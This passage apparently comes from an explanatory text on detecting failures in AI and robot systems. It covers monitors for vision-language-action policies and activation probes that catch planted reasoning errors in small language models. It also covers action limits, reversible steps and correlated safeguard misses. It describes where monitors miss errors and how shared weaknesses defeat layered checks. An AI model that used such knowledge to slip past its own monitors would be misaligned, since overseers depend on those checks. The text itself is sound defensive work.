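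Learning from failures helps less when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. With the policy π0, SAFE's F1 score averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because the policy failed so often. Adding deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions to SAFE's data raised its score to 0.54. With another policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

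### Mistakes that look normal throughout

Suppose someone tells a robot to pick up the red cup, and it smoothly picks up the blue cup it handled in training. The scene is familiar, so the features are ordinary. Each plan continues the last one, the gripper goes where the robot planned, and the attempt takes the usual time. Every signal in VLA-FAIL stays low, because the signals measure whether the robot's behavior is typical and consistent, and here it is both. Seligmann and colleagues list ignoring an instruction and confidently stopping among the failures their monitor can miss.

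To catch such a mistake, a monitor needs information about what the robot was supposed to achieve. A vision-language model that compares the video with the instruction might detect the wrong cup, and SAFE might detect it if its training data included similar failures.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report a set of tasks on which all the detectors they tested were weak. Their own method makes four copies of π0.5, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and measures how much the copies' planned movements differ from one another and from the original's. When they moved objects in one group of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time, and five detectors separated its failures from its successes with AUROCs of 0.37 to 0.64. In another group of tasks with moved objects, the same detectors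 scored 0.78 to 0.96.

The results don't establish why the first group was so hard. One possible reason is a tendency that Zhang and colleagues found in π0.5, which often reached for where an object used to stand. If small changes to the weights leave that tendency intact, all the copies reach for the same empty spot.

### Errors visible inside a language model

A language model that works in steps can build on a wrong result without any sign of doubt. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* whether the model's internal activations reveal the error when its output doesn't. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 900 additional versions in which the answer to one earlier step was wrong, for example ten times too large. For each of five model variants, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the corrupted versions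 from the clean ones using the activations at one layer.

| Signal | AUROC for detecting a wrong earlier step | AUROC for predicting that the error will spoil the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal activations | 0.985 to 0.997 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Best measure of output uncertainty | 0.57 to 0.69 | Not reported for all five |

The probes worked on problems and kinds of error absent from their training data. When one kind of error was held out, the AUROC was still above 0.91 in every case. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify errors. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rate was about the same at both.

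But as the second column shows, a probe can detect that something earlier in the record is wrong, but can't predict whether the model will recover. An operator who acts on every alarm can therefore do harm. On 65 corrupted problems, Goel and colleagues had one model redo the previous step whenever the probe gave an alarm. This corrected 21 final answers and spoiled 16 that had been right. Generating four continuations and keeping the one with the least suspicious activations corrected 4 and spoiled 1, but needed about ten times as much computation.

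The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and solved at most 31% of even the clean problems. The errors were also planted, so the study doesn't show that a probe would detect a mistake an agent makes by itself. A company that reaches a model only through an online service can't use a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

### A recall that leaves the cause open

In May 2025 the self-driving taxi company Waymo filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo reported 16 collisions between 2022 and late 2024 in which its vehicles hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody was injured, and the company had installed new software by the time of the recall.

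According to the recall, the risk comes from one generation of Waymo's driving software. The recall doesn't show whether the software failed to detect the barriers or detected them but treated the way as clear. It also includes no confidence scores, so readers can't tell from it whether a confidence threshold or a distance check would have stopped the vehicles. Operators often have to protect against errors before they know the cause.

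### Limits that work without recognising the error

A fixed limit forbids an action regardless of the classifier's confidence. In the merging audit, 45 of the 60 confident errors occurred when another car was closing from behind at 1 to 1.5 m/s. Suppose the designer forbids the car to merge without asking whenever the closing speed is 1 m/s or more. If all 150 accepted actions in that range were merges, the car would ask before each one, which would prevent the 45 errors. Coverage would fall from 80.2% to 78.7%, and selective risk from 0.75% to 0.19%. The limit would add 3.3 questions per error prevented, compared with 17 for the distance check. A new audit would have to confirm these figures.

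Limits on a software agent's actions can cap the total damage it does. An agent that may spend up to €20 on each purchase and make up to 100 purchases a day can waste at most €2,000 a day, even if every decision is wrong. The €20 limit alone would not cap the total, because the agent could make any number of purchases.

A limit is dangerous if it rules out the only safe action. A rule against hard braking would make rides more comfortable, but it would also prevent an emergency stop. The designer has to make sure that every state still has a safe action, usually by providing a backup controller, such as the one García and Fernández used for their helicopter. For the merging car, the backup could be a short program that returns the car to its original lane and keeps it a safe distance from the car in front.

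The backup has to take over while there is still time to recover. In state B the gap disappears after 2.5 seconds. If returning to the lane takes 1.5 seconds, the backup must start within the first second. All three signs described earlier appear in time, the slowest after 0.83 seconds. A smoothed signal that needs seven steps of 0.2 seconds would be too late, at 1.4 seconds, and so would a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react. An operator can do this calculation for each dangerous action and reject any monitor that is too slow for it.

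State C needs a different remedy because the record doesn't show the second car. An independent sensor, such as a radar aimed at the far lane, could stop the merge if it can block the action directly. Adding its reading to the classifier's features instead would fail, as adding closing speed did, if the far lane was empty in every demonstration.

Breaking an action into reversible steps gives such evidence time to appear. The car can signal, move to the edge of its lane, pause for a moment, and then cross. If the second car comes into view during the pause, the first can wait for it to pass instead of colliding with it. A software agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or save a message as a draft instead of sending it. This helps only if the result is reviewed, by a person or an automated check, before the system makes it permanent.

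The operator can require approval every time for actions that can't be undone. At the merging audit's error rate of about one in 134, asking is worthwhile whenever an error is more than about 134 times as bad as a question. Wrongly deleting a customer database is far worse than that, so an agent should ask first even if its confidence is 0.999. The person who approves, like the teacher in state C, needs to see more than the agent's own record.

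### Checks that share a weakness

Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards gives their combined miss rate only if they miss errors independently of each other. For example, if two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors will pass both.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 errors have a cause that defeats both checks, such as mud on the only camera. Each check misses those 5, plus 5 of the other 95, which makes 10 in total. If the remaining misses are independent, the number that passes both checks is

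5 + 95 × (5/95)² = 5.26

This is more than five times what the product suggests. The table extends the calculation to a third check.

| Safeguards | Errors missed, by multiplying | Errors missed, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% |
| Two checks | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three checks, all with the same weakness | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Two checks, and a weaker one that misses 20% of errors but doesn't depend on the camera | 0.2% | 1.1% |

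A third check of the same kind achieves almost nothing. The weaker check helps far more because it still works when the camera is dirty.

In the tests of VLA-FAIL on Drawer with π0.5, feature distance missed 39% of failures at its threshold and plan disagreement missed 50%. If these misses were independent, the two signals together would have missed 19.5% of failures, but they missed 31%. Some failures were evidently hard for both signals, which is unsurprising because both come from the same network and the same cameras.

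The merging car's safeguards also share weaknesses. If the closing-speed sensor sticks at 0, state B looks exactly like a safe demonstration, and the distance check and the fixed limit both fail. The forecast check would still stop the merge after 0.17 seconds, because it depends on the measured gap. But a fault in the gap sensor, such as reading the space over a trailer's low bed as a gap, could mislead the classifier, the forecast and the backup controller.

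An auditor can measure part of this overlap by recording the result of every check for every error. In the merging audit, the confidence check missed 100 of 300 errors. Suppose the distance check, on its own, missed 140. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about 47 errors (300 × 100/300 × 140/300), but the audit found 60 that both missed.

Rare shared causes may not occur during the audit, so the auditor should also create them on a closed track or in a simulator. The auditor could cover the camera, freeze the closing-speed reading at 0 or feed in a false gap length, and check after each change which safeguards still work.
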